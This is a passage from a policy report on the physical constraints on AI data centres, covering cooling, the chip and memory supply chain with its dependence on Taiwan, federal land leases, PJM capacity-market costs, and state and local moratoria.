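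Warmer coolant weakens the trade-off between water and power. On a 38 °C day, a dry cooler can remove heat from 45 °C coolant but not from 30 °C coolant. Vera Rubin accepts coolant at up to 45 °C. At that temperature, dry coolers alone would suffice for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land, according to Zhang and colleagues. In about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and temperature they modelled, dry cooling had a slightly lower annual PUE than evaporative cooling, whose spray pumps ran continuously. But the remaining hours, up to 44 a year, would fall in the hottest weather, when a power limit matters most.

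Warm coolant also makes current chips less efficient, because hotter transistors leak more current. Zhang and colleagues found that, with evaporative cooling, a site's total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, PUE kept improving, but total electricity use rose. It is not yet clear whether Vera Rubin avoids this loss of efficiency.

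Local limits on water can push a developer towards dry cooling. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Cerrillos and ordered a new assessment of how climate change would affect Santiago's aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said the next one would use air cooling (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Air cooling would spare the aquifer but probably increase electricity demand on hot days.

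### Outages in hot weather

Heat has already shut down data centres. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, Google and Oracle sites in London failed (Bordoloi, 2022, *The latest victim of Climate Change*). In June 2026 the chillers at a Portsmouth hospital's data centre broke down during record heat. The hospital declared a critical incident, lost some digital services and had to move appointments, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

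*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud failures mainly to cooling problems, software bugs and hardware limits rather than cyberattacks. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's data-centre capacity is at risk from heat, drought or water stress. That figure measures exposure and does not mean that half of all sites will fail.

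The London and Portsmouth sites served cloud customers and a hospital, so they are weak evidence about large AI campuses. But dense racks leave operators less time to react when cooling fails. If the loop held 100 litres of water for each 135-kilowatt rack and the outdoor equipment stopped, the water would warm by 20 °C in about a minute. Operators therefore need spare pumps and backup power for the cooling as well as the computers.

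### Chillers and coolant units

Liquid-cooled halls need coolant distribution units, whose pumps and heat exchangers link the racks' cooling loop to the building's. Many sites also need chillers. There is much less evidence of shortages for this equipment than for transformers and turbines. Vincent (2026), in *DCF Tours*, describes how liquid cooling has moved from specialised engineering to industrial-scale production at CoolIT Systems, a Calgary manufacturer owned by Ecolab. That suggests supply is growing, but it does not establish how long buyers wait.

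Developers can also work around a shortage of cooling equipment more easily than a shortage of large transformers. Large sites use many identical cooling modules side by side, so a builder can open a hall in stages as the modules arrive. A site that runs its coolant warm may need few or no chillers.

### Cooling in security planning

Security planners seldom treat cooling as a separate limit. Executive Order 14141 addressed it in detail but is no longer in force. Clancy and Naugle count water among the supplies a rival might attack, but their model includes cooling only through each rack's cooling needs and water use. They add that a rival could stir up local opposition to the water projects that data centres depend on. Members of Congress have asked about water at military bases, which is again a question of siting.

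Most of the evidence on cooling concerns water and where to build, and little of it covers equipment. Planners can reasonably leave pumps and chillers to the market, but peak water supply deserves more attention. Lebanon signed its water agreement in November 2025 and will not receive the full supply until 2031, about as long as the wait for a new gas turbine.

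## Chip, memory and packaging supply

A data centre with power and cooling still needs accelerators, and making an accelerator takes companies in several countries. An American firm usually designs the chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it with Dutch machines, two South Korean companies and one American company supply the memory, and another Taiwanese factory joins the chip and memory. At several of these stages, one to three companies supply almost the whole world.

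### From design to server

NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the accelerators that American data centres use, but none of them owns a factory that could make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, printing each design layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with it.

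ASML expects to make about 30% more standard EUV machines in 2027, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures by SEC-API.io, which sells access to such filings. Chipmakers now wait 12–24 months for new equipment, up from about six months. TSMC orders its tools well in advance and told investors in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

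A finished wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. On the most advanced production lines, 15–50% of dies fail testing. Those that pass need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A failed package is expensive because it wastes a working processor and its memory. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the finished accelerators in racks. Many firms can do this, so assembly rarely limits supply. When Supermicro's revenue fell short in mid-2026, the company blamed customers' delays with power, cooling and networking.

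| Stage | Main firms | Concentration | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | NVIDIA's chips used 69% of the world's HBM in 2025 | Designers plan with TSMC years ahead |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker | About 30% more output in 2027 |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) | 85–95% of capacity | About two years for a factory in Taiwan; five to seven for a new process |
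| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Almost all supply | At least two years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all high-end accelerators | Capacity grew nearly fivefold in 2024 and 2025 |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, contract manufacturers | Many suppliers | Seldom the limit |

TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives the two-year figure for a Taiwanese factory, and *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the one for memory.

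### Which part ran short

Chip production follows the same rule as a data centre, in that the scarcest input sets the total:

**accelerators made = the smallest of (sets of good logic dies, HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator, packages the lines can complete)**

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates which of the three was scarcest, covering the four American designers from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, researchers estimated how many accelerators each firm sold, added chips still in stock or in production, and multiplied by the number of parts in each model. They allowed for failed dies and packages, and dated demand for parts earlier than the sale, because a factory finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale and packaging starts about eight weeks before.

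Epoch AI then compared this demand with total supply, which it had to estimate indirectly. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's estimated 90% share gives 445,000 worldwide. The research firm SemiAnalysis had a similar estimate for TSMC alone, at 385,000. For HBM, Epoch AI divided a supplier's revenue by its market share. It based its packaging estimate on industry reports because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity.

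| Part | Four designers' share, 2024 | Four designers' share, 2025 | NVIDIA alone, 2024 | NVIDIA alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| Packaging | 98% in the last quarter | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the share they used fell to about 84% by the end of 2025. Memory became the main shortage in 2025. The designers were building chips that needed far more memory. Their share of the memory supply also rose because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers.

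Logic supply was less of a problem, because most advanced wafers go into phones and computers, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those devices. Another Epoch AI calculation, which uses a longer lag for logic, puts the designers' 2025 share slightly higher, at about 12%, but still finds that packaging and memory were the main limits. Logic supply may tighten as NVIDIA moves to the 3-nanometre process for Vera Rubin, because it will compete with Apple and others for those wafers.

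The annual totals are more reliable than the quarterly ones. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI had to infer how many of each chip were sold and guess what was in NVIDIA's $21.4 billion of inventory. But the gap between a 90% share of HBM and a 10% share of logic is too large to be caused by such errors.

Epoch AI's data ends in 2025, and packaging has become scarce again since then. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. SEC-API.io expects the packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026 and to stop limiting production during 2027. This is plausible because TSMC has expanded packaging much faster than the industry can build memory factories.

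### The memory shortage

Each new accelerator carries more memory than the last. NVIDIA's H100 had 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. Enough HBM for a million H200s would equip only about 490,000 B300s. Designers accept the higher memory use because memory speed limits much of the work of running a model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

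The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 52% of component cost at the start of 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. Even if every cost were at the end of its range that gives memory the smallest share, memory would still have been more than half of the total in late 2025.

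HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The 288 gigabytes in one B300 use wafer capacity that could have made about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Memory makers have moved production towards HBM, so the shortage has spread to memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers.

During the shortage, memory prices have risen more than output. Contract prices for DRAM, the type of memory used in both HBM and ordinary computers, rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58–63% in the second, roughly tripling in six months. Micron's sales volume grew by only a few per cent in its latest quarter, while its prices rose about 60%.

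Company filings from 2026 support Epoch AI's finding. All six memory and storage companies in SEC-API.io's survey had sold out. NVIDIA's binding supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly to secure memory. AMD added an "industry wide memory shortage" to its formal list of risks, which is stronger evidence than a remark on an earnings call because lawyers review such lists.

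Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts of the same. Another CSIS study, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, projects no relief from SK Hynix's new factories until at least late 2027. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a forecast for the consultancy Gartner, Masters (2026) expects no real rebalancing before 2028. These dates fit factory construction times, since a factory begun in 2026 could hardly produce much before 2028.

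Forecasts for later years disagree. SK Hynix's chief executive has called 2027 the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company said the shortage could last through 2030. Customers had already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

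SK Hynix has an interest in this forecast because fear of a long shortage encourages customers to sign such contracts. Its third-quarter operating profit was about 80% of revenue. Investors seem less sure, and even after a rally its shares were about half their mid-year peak. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' concern that record spending could lead to oversupply. Memory makers have overbuilt before, and the new factories will open whether or not AI companies can still pay for the chips.

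### Materials and smaller parts

Some shortages start further back in the supply chain. Packages sit on substrates, small boards that carry power and signals to the rest of the server. The chip designer Marvell has paid $870 million in deposits to reserve wafers and substrates. In July 2026 Intel described one of the most severe supply constraints in its history, covering advanced logic, raw silicon wafers, memory and substrates.

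Coherent makes lasers for the optical cables that link racks, and says its main limit is production capacity for indium phosphide, the crystal the lasers need. A large training cluster needs fast links between its racks, although a single accelerator can work without such a laser.

China has also shown how a supplier could use materials as leverage. In October 2025 it announced export licensing rules that singled out advanced chipmaking. The rules covered rare earths, which are metals with many uses in electronics and machinery. China suspended them the following month as part of a trade truce with the United States. The rules threatened chip production more than they interrupted it.

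### The dependence on Taiwan

The United States uses most of the world's AI hardware but makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. The main suppliers are in friendly countries, so the chief worry is disrupted production rather than a deliberate refusal to sell. War, blockade or disaster could stop production in Taiwan whatever its government or TSMC wanted, and no other country has enough factories to take over.

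TSMC's packaging plants are in six parts of Taiwan, according to 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, a Chinese report on their expansion. That spreads the risk from an earthquake but not from a blockade of the whole island. A blockade would stop memory going in and accelerators coming out, so South Korean HBM would pile up with few packaging lines able to use it. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade could cut off the electricity its factories need.

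Epoch AI collected its figures to study shortages, but they also allow a rough estimate of how long stocks would last. In January 2026, NVIDIA held finished products that had cost $8.8 billion to make. About three-quarters of that, or $6.6 billion, was probably data-centre GPUs. Some $2.45 billion of it was H200s that NVIDIA probably meant to sell to China, which leaves about $4.15 billion of newer models. NVIDIA's use of components in late 2025 was roughly:

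**$11.2 billion of HBM a quarter × 75% used by NVIDIA ÷ 63% (memory's share of cost) ÷ 13 weeks = about $1 billion a week**

At that rate the newer GPUs would run out in about four weeks, and the H200s would last a little over two more. This assumes that all the stock was outside Taiwan, that memory's share of NVIDIA's costs matched the average for the four designers, and that stocks have since grown in line with sales. NVIDIA also had $8.8 billion of unfinished products, but many of these would have been on packaging lines in Taiwan. TSMC puts its own stock at 87 days, but the same applies there, since this is largely wafers still moving through its factories. Epoch AI's model assumes that most of NVIDIA's finished and nearly finished stock sells within about a quarter, which is a reasonable upper limit.

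Existing data centres would keep running, so the immediate loss would be new capacity. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate, a six-month halt would leave the world with about 37% less AI compute than it would otherwise have had (1 − 1/√2.5). The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because stocks would cover the first weeks and Chinese companies make some accelerators in China. After production restarted, about ten weeks would pass between the first finished wafer and the first new accelerator.

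An earthquake would probably do less damage to supply. One centred in Chiayi county in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), largely in ruined wafers, but production soon resumed. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the company has since been turning part of Chiayi into one of the world's largest packaging bases. A stronger earthquake there could damage packaging, the stage with the fewest substitutes.

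### What Arizona could replace

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use this generation of technology. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at the factory, or 240,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used around 345,000 advanced wafers in 2025. At its planned rate, the factory could in principle have supplied about 70% of those wafers.

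In practice it would supply much less. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026, and AMD and others also use it. Google's newest TPUs and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin need the 3-nanometre process, which will not reach volume production in Arizona until 2027. Demand has also grown a lot since 2025.

Packaging is the more serious obstacle. TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029 (Reuters, 2026, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*). It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until those lines open, TSMC can make Blackwell processors in Arizona, but not many of them can be turned into finished accelerators there. Intel and Samsung have their own packaging methods, but a customer would normally have to adapt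 and retest a chip designed for TSMC's.

### What US policy has delivered

The US government has used subsidies, tariffs and a direct stake in a chipmaker to bring chip production to the United States. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown to $265 billion. President Trump said $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, but TSMC corrected the figure. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the plan includes 12 factories and packaging plants. One was producing chips in volume at the time of the ceremony.

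| TSMC site in Arizona | Process | Position in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Building finished, equipment going in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and a later process | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | Not announced | Site preparation began by July 2026 | No date |
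| Fifth factory | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | By 2029 |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the equipment schedule comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). In October, TSMC narrowed its target for the second factory to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its results call.

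The CHIPS Act is only partly responsible for the factory TSMC now runs in the United States. TSMC announced the project in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law, although federal grants later supported a larger version. The first factory took more than four years from announcement to volume production. The subsidies have helped to show that an American plant can match Taiwan's quality, which was uncertain at the start, but the American plant is still more expensive to run. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later.

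For memory, the CHIPS Act is helping to pay for some of SK Hynix's planned American facilities. These have not yet added to the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part in shortest supply.

The effect of tariffs is harder to separate from that of demand. The Commerce Department attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion investment to a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, under which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States. The threat of tariffs probably helped to secure the deal. TSMC says its main reason for investing is strong demand from American customers, and Wei told analysts that the schedule would depend on the market. CIGI argues that trade barriers raise costs and lengthen delivery times until the factories open.

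The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. It paid with grants it had already awarded, so the deal changed the terms of federal support but added little money. That autumn, Intel began volume production of its own most advanced chips in Arizona, at a factory it had started building in 2021, long before the government took its stake. The factory adds to American capacity for processors, but its output doesn't replace the accelerators TSMC makes.

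More chip capacity will open in the United States from 2027, but TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan. It plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there over the next several years, compared with five or six in all other countries combined. By 2030 the United States will be able to make a larger share of its own accelerators, but most of the world's supply will probably still depend on Taiwan.

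## Land, permits, local opposition and who pays

A developer that has ordered chips and found a power supplier still needs permission to build. In the United States, that permission comes mostly from states, counties and towns. Many have begun to refuse it, partly because of a dispute over who pays for the power.

### From a plot to a working site

A developer usually starts with an option on a piece of land, which reserves the plot while engineers check the power lines, water and ground. A private owner can sell to anyone, but to use federal land a developer needs a lease from the agency that holds it.

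The next step is environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to a lease of federal land because the lease is a federal decision. On private land, the Act applies only if the project needs a federal permit or substantial federal money. Separate permits cover the exhaust from turbines and backup generators, the water a site discharges and any wetland it fills. State agencies issue many of these permits, but in some places a tribe, a local body or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does. In May 2026 the EPA launched an online map showing who issues each permit at each location (EPA, 2026).

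The city or county then decides whether its zoning allows a data centre on the plot. If the zoning does not, the developer needs a rezoning, with public hearings and a vote by local officials. In some states residents can put the question on the ballot.

To connect to the grid, the developer signs an agreement with a utility. The state regulates the utility's retail rates, and the federal regulator FERC has authority over the wholesale market. Hiring construction workers requires no comparable approval, but a shortage of electricians and pipefitters still delays a site, and the delay is longer when several campuses are hiring in the same region.

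| Step | Who can stop it on private land | Who can stop it on federal land |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The owner | The agency that holds it |
| Environmental review and permits | Mostly state agencies; federal ones in some cases | The leasing agency, and whoever issues air and water permits |
| Zoning | City or county, sometimes voters directly | Usually nobody locally |
| Grid agreement | Utility, grid operator, state regulator, FERC | The same, unless the site stays off the grid |
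| Construction labour | Nobody, but shortages delay work | Nobody, but shortages delay work |

Courts can also halt a project at several of these steps. The federal government can speed up its own reviews, as Executive Order 14318 does, but on private land most of the other vetoes remain. Building on federal land removes more of them.

### What came of the federal land

The Energy Department chose four sites on 24 July 2025, the day after Trump signed Order 14318: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By October 2026 two of the four had named partners, according to *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* (Lyons-Burt, 2026). At Savannah River, the department's nuclear weapons agency picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum plans a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of on-site generation,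 using gas at first and advanced nuclear reactors later.

The Army selected the first companies to build data centres on its bases in March 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the sites. The Army expected the Fort Bliss site to start operating in the 2027 financial year and the Dugway site in 2029. It said the deal was "not yet final" because the companies had won only the right to negotiate. The planned leases run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

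The Army's announcement gives no capacity in megawatts. According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, the Army's original request for proposals required at least 100 megawatts of on-site generation and a plan to power the full site within five years of the lease. Each project would cost about $2 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *以土地换算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. At Epoch AI's average costs, that would pay for about 53 megawatts of computers and buildings, or about 167 megawatts if the tenants bought their own servers. Both figures are far below the gigawatt planned at Savannah River, though the acreage leaves room to expand.

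Wallstreetcn also describes Air Force invitations covering five bases in 2025 and later three more in Alaska. Most of the military sites added after Fort Bliss and Dugway still had no contract in August 2026.

The Army's later requests put power first. On 15 June 2026 it asked for proposals to build commercial power plants on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. That request covered seven installations. A request dated 19 November covers nine, and asks for power plants with data centres beside them if possible (J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026)). The nine, which Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists, are:

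- Joint Base Lewis-McChord (Washington)
- Fort Bragg (North Carolina)
- Fort Hood (Texas)
- Fort McCoy (Wisconsin)
- Fort Rucker (Alabama)
- Pine Bluff Arsenal (Arkansas)
- Blue Grass Army Depot (Kentucky)
- Tooele Army Depot (Utah)
- Sierra Army Depot (California)

The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids close on 18 January 2027. The Army will consider a power plant on its own, but proposals "for a data center-only will not be considered", according to the solicitation quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

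Developers must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. A base that needs 30 megawatts, for example, would use about 10,000 megawatt-hours in that time, far more than a practical battery could hold, so the developer would need generators and a secure supply of fuel. The Army is using land to obtain backup power it would otherwise have to pay for, much as Order 14141 used land to obtain model tests.

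| Federal offer | Latest stage announced | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, four sites | Partners named at two; lease under negotiation at Savannah River | 1 GW at Savannah River |
| Army, Fort Bliss | Exclusive negotiations (March 2026) | 1,384 acres |
| Army, Dugway | Exclusive negotiations (March 2026) | 1,201 acres |
| Army, power plants at seven bases | Request for proposals (June 2026) | Not given |
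| Army, power and data centres at nine bases | Bids due January 2027 | Not given |

None of these announcements reports a signed lease or any operating capacity. Sixteen months after Order 14318, the federal land programme had identified sites and partners to negotiate with, while private developers had brought gigawatts of capacity into service on their own land.

Members of Congress have objected to the plans for data centres on military bases. *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026) reports complaints that the sites would strain power supplies and use a great deal of cooling water, and that the plans neglect the burden on nearby communities. Prior names no member, committee or bill, so it is hard to tell how serious the opposition is. The Army's terms partly address these complaints by requiring on-site power and, according to Wallstreetcn,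 no net use of water. Defence officials reply that data centres on bases would be more secure and reduce reliance on commercial cloud companies. That argument is weak for Fort Bliss and Dugway, because commercial companies would own and run the data centres there.

### How a forecast raises today's price

Elsewhere the argument is mostly about money, and the clearest case is the capacity market run by the grid operator PJM. In this market, power plants earn money for being available in a future year, separately from what they earn for the electricity they sell. The auction of December 2025 covered the year starting in June 2027. Somewhat simplified, it worked like this:

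1. Utilities estimate how much large new load they expect, and PJM uses those estimates in its forecast of peak demand.
2. PJM adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, with a target of 20% for 2027/28.
3. Plant owners offer capacity at a price. PJM takes the cheapest offers first, and the last one it needs sets the price for everybody.
4. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for the capacity and recover the cost from their customers.

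A data centre that exists only in a forecast can therefore raise the price, and a small addition can raise it a lot. Suppose owners of 130 gigawatts of plants would accept $100 a day for each megawatt, and all other owners want $300. If the region needs 128 gigawatts, the price is $100 and the total is $12.8 million a day. If five gigawatts of data centres are then added to the forecast, the region needs 133 gigawatts, the price rises to $300 and the total rises to $39.9 million a day. Demand has risen by 4% and the cost has tripled, and most of the extra money goes to plants that were already there.

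The real auction ended at its price ceiling. PJM bought 134,479 megawatts at $333.44 per megawatt-day, according to PJM (2025), and the delivery year includes a leap day:

**134,479 megawatts × $333.44 × 366 days = about $16.4 billion**

Three years earlier the price had been $28.92, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey. Even at the price ceiling, PJM got a reserve of only 14.4%.

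Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, then calculated that the auction would have cost $6.5 billion, or 40%, less without any data centres in the forecast. Facilities that did not yet exist accounted for about $6.2 billion of that difference, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

The $6.5 billion estimate largely kept the supply of power plants as it was. With less demand expected, some owners might have retired plants or postponed new ones, in which case the price would have fallen less. The estimate is therefore narrower than the amount data centres have added to household bills, although politicians and campaigners often treat the two as the same. In comments on an earlier auction quoted by RTO Insider, the monitor said supply would have tightened eventually even without data centres, but slowly enough for the market to respond.

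The auction's price limits, by contrast, lower the estimate of data centres' effect. Without them the auction would have cost about $26.3 billion, and a minimum price kept the modelled cost from falling further. Sofi notes that the monitor thinks this minimum significantly reduced the measured effect of data centres. The actual bill is less than $16.4 billion because some utilities own plants or have private contracts and do not pay the auction price on all their load. Data centres and other businesses pay part of that smaller bill.

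In its report on the shortfall, PJM blames an unprecedented surge in data-centre demand and "the realities of global supply chain friction". Both explanations can be true, because turbine and transformer shortages kept new plants from coming online in response to the high price.

The accuracy of the demand forecast is also disputed. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, complained that utilities in the region expected 32 gigawatts of new data-centre load by 2028, about as much as national forecasts allowed for the whole country. At the office's figure of $30 billion a gigawatt, that would take $960 billion of investment in a few years. PJM has since tightened its screening, but the next auction, for 2028/29, again cost $16.4 billion, of which the monitor attributed $6.3 billion to data centres. Over four auctions, the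 monitor has attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to data centres, according to Utility Dive.

If the data centres are not built, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need, although it would give them a larger reserve against blackouts. If the data centres open on time, the region will be short of power. Both risks make the data centres unpopular with existing electricity customers.

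### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, bring or buy new power for their data centres, and to pay for all the grid upgrades they require. They would negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also promised to hire and train locally, and to provide backup generation for the grid in emergencies.

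If a utility builds a $200 million substation for a campus that closes after three years, its other customers would ordinarily have to cover the remaining cost. Under the pledge to pay for unused power, the company keeps paying instead.

Higher capacity prices are harder to deal with. In the example above, the five gigawatts of data centres could pay their full capacity bill of $1.5 million a day, and everyone else would still pay $25.6 million a day more than before. Only new supply that arrives with the demand prevents this, because buying an existing plant's output adds nothing to the region's supply. That makes "build, bring or buy" the most important part of the pledge. It is also the hardest to keep, because new turbines take much longer to arrive than a campus takes to build.

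Trump declared these promises national policy, but the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) sets no penalty for breaking them. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the approach as self-commitment in place of new legal mandates, and the Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) noted that it came with few details. The House of Representatives has since passed a Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously, according to ExecutiveGov, but the House alone cannot make it law.

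Sofi identifies divided authority as a deeper difficulty. FERC and PJM decide how uncertain demand enters the wholesale market, while states decide how utilities divide the resulting costs among retail customers. Ohio's regulator can make a data centre pay for its own substation, but it cannot change the regional capacity price or make a data centre in Virginia compensate households in Ohio.

The administration has tried to close the gap through agreements. In January 2026 it reached a deal with governors in PJM's region intended to bring in more than $15 billion of new power plants, limit what existing plants earn in the capacity market, and charge data centres for the generation built for them. In July it opened the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power companies. EPA says the pledge will now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, but that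 figure reflects the signatories' reach and does not show that bills have fallen.

### New York's pause and the local votes

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, to give the state time to study the issue. It pauses state environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)). Applications the state had already deemed complete can go ahead, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Facilities for manufacturing, research, education and health care are exempt, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

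During the pause, the state will prepare one general environmental study of large data centres as a basis for common rules. The state's concerns include energy, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Hochul's order also cites the risk that New Yorkers might pay for power lines built for customers who never come, the same kind of risk that troubles PJM's critics.

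The state legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would also impose lasting obligations on developers. It had not yet reached the governor in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

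Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe the industry's fear that other states would follow. None has done so yet. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen legislatures have considered restrictions and that Maine's approved a moratorium, which the governor vetoed. Local governments have acted much faster. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*).

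In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 measures that supported them.

| Measures approved | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
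| Six-month moratoria | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |

Some of these rules have low thresholds. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day now needs voter approval. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four rezonings that would have allowed data centres on residential land. The one exception to the pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

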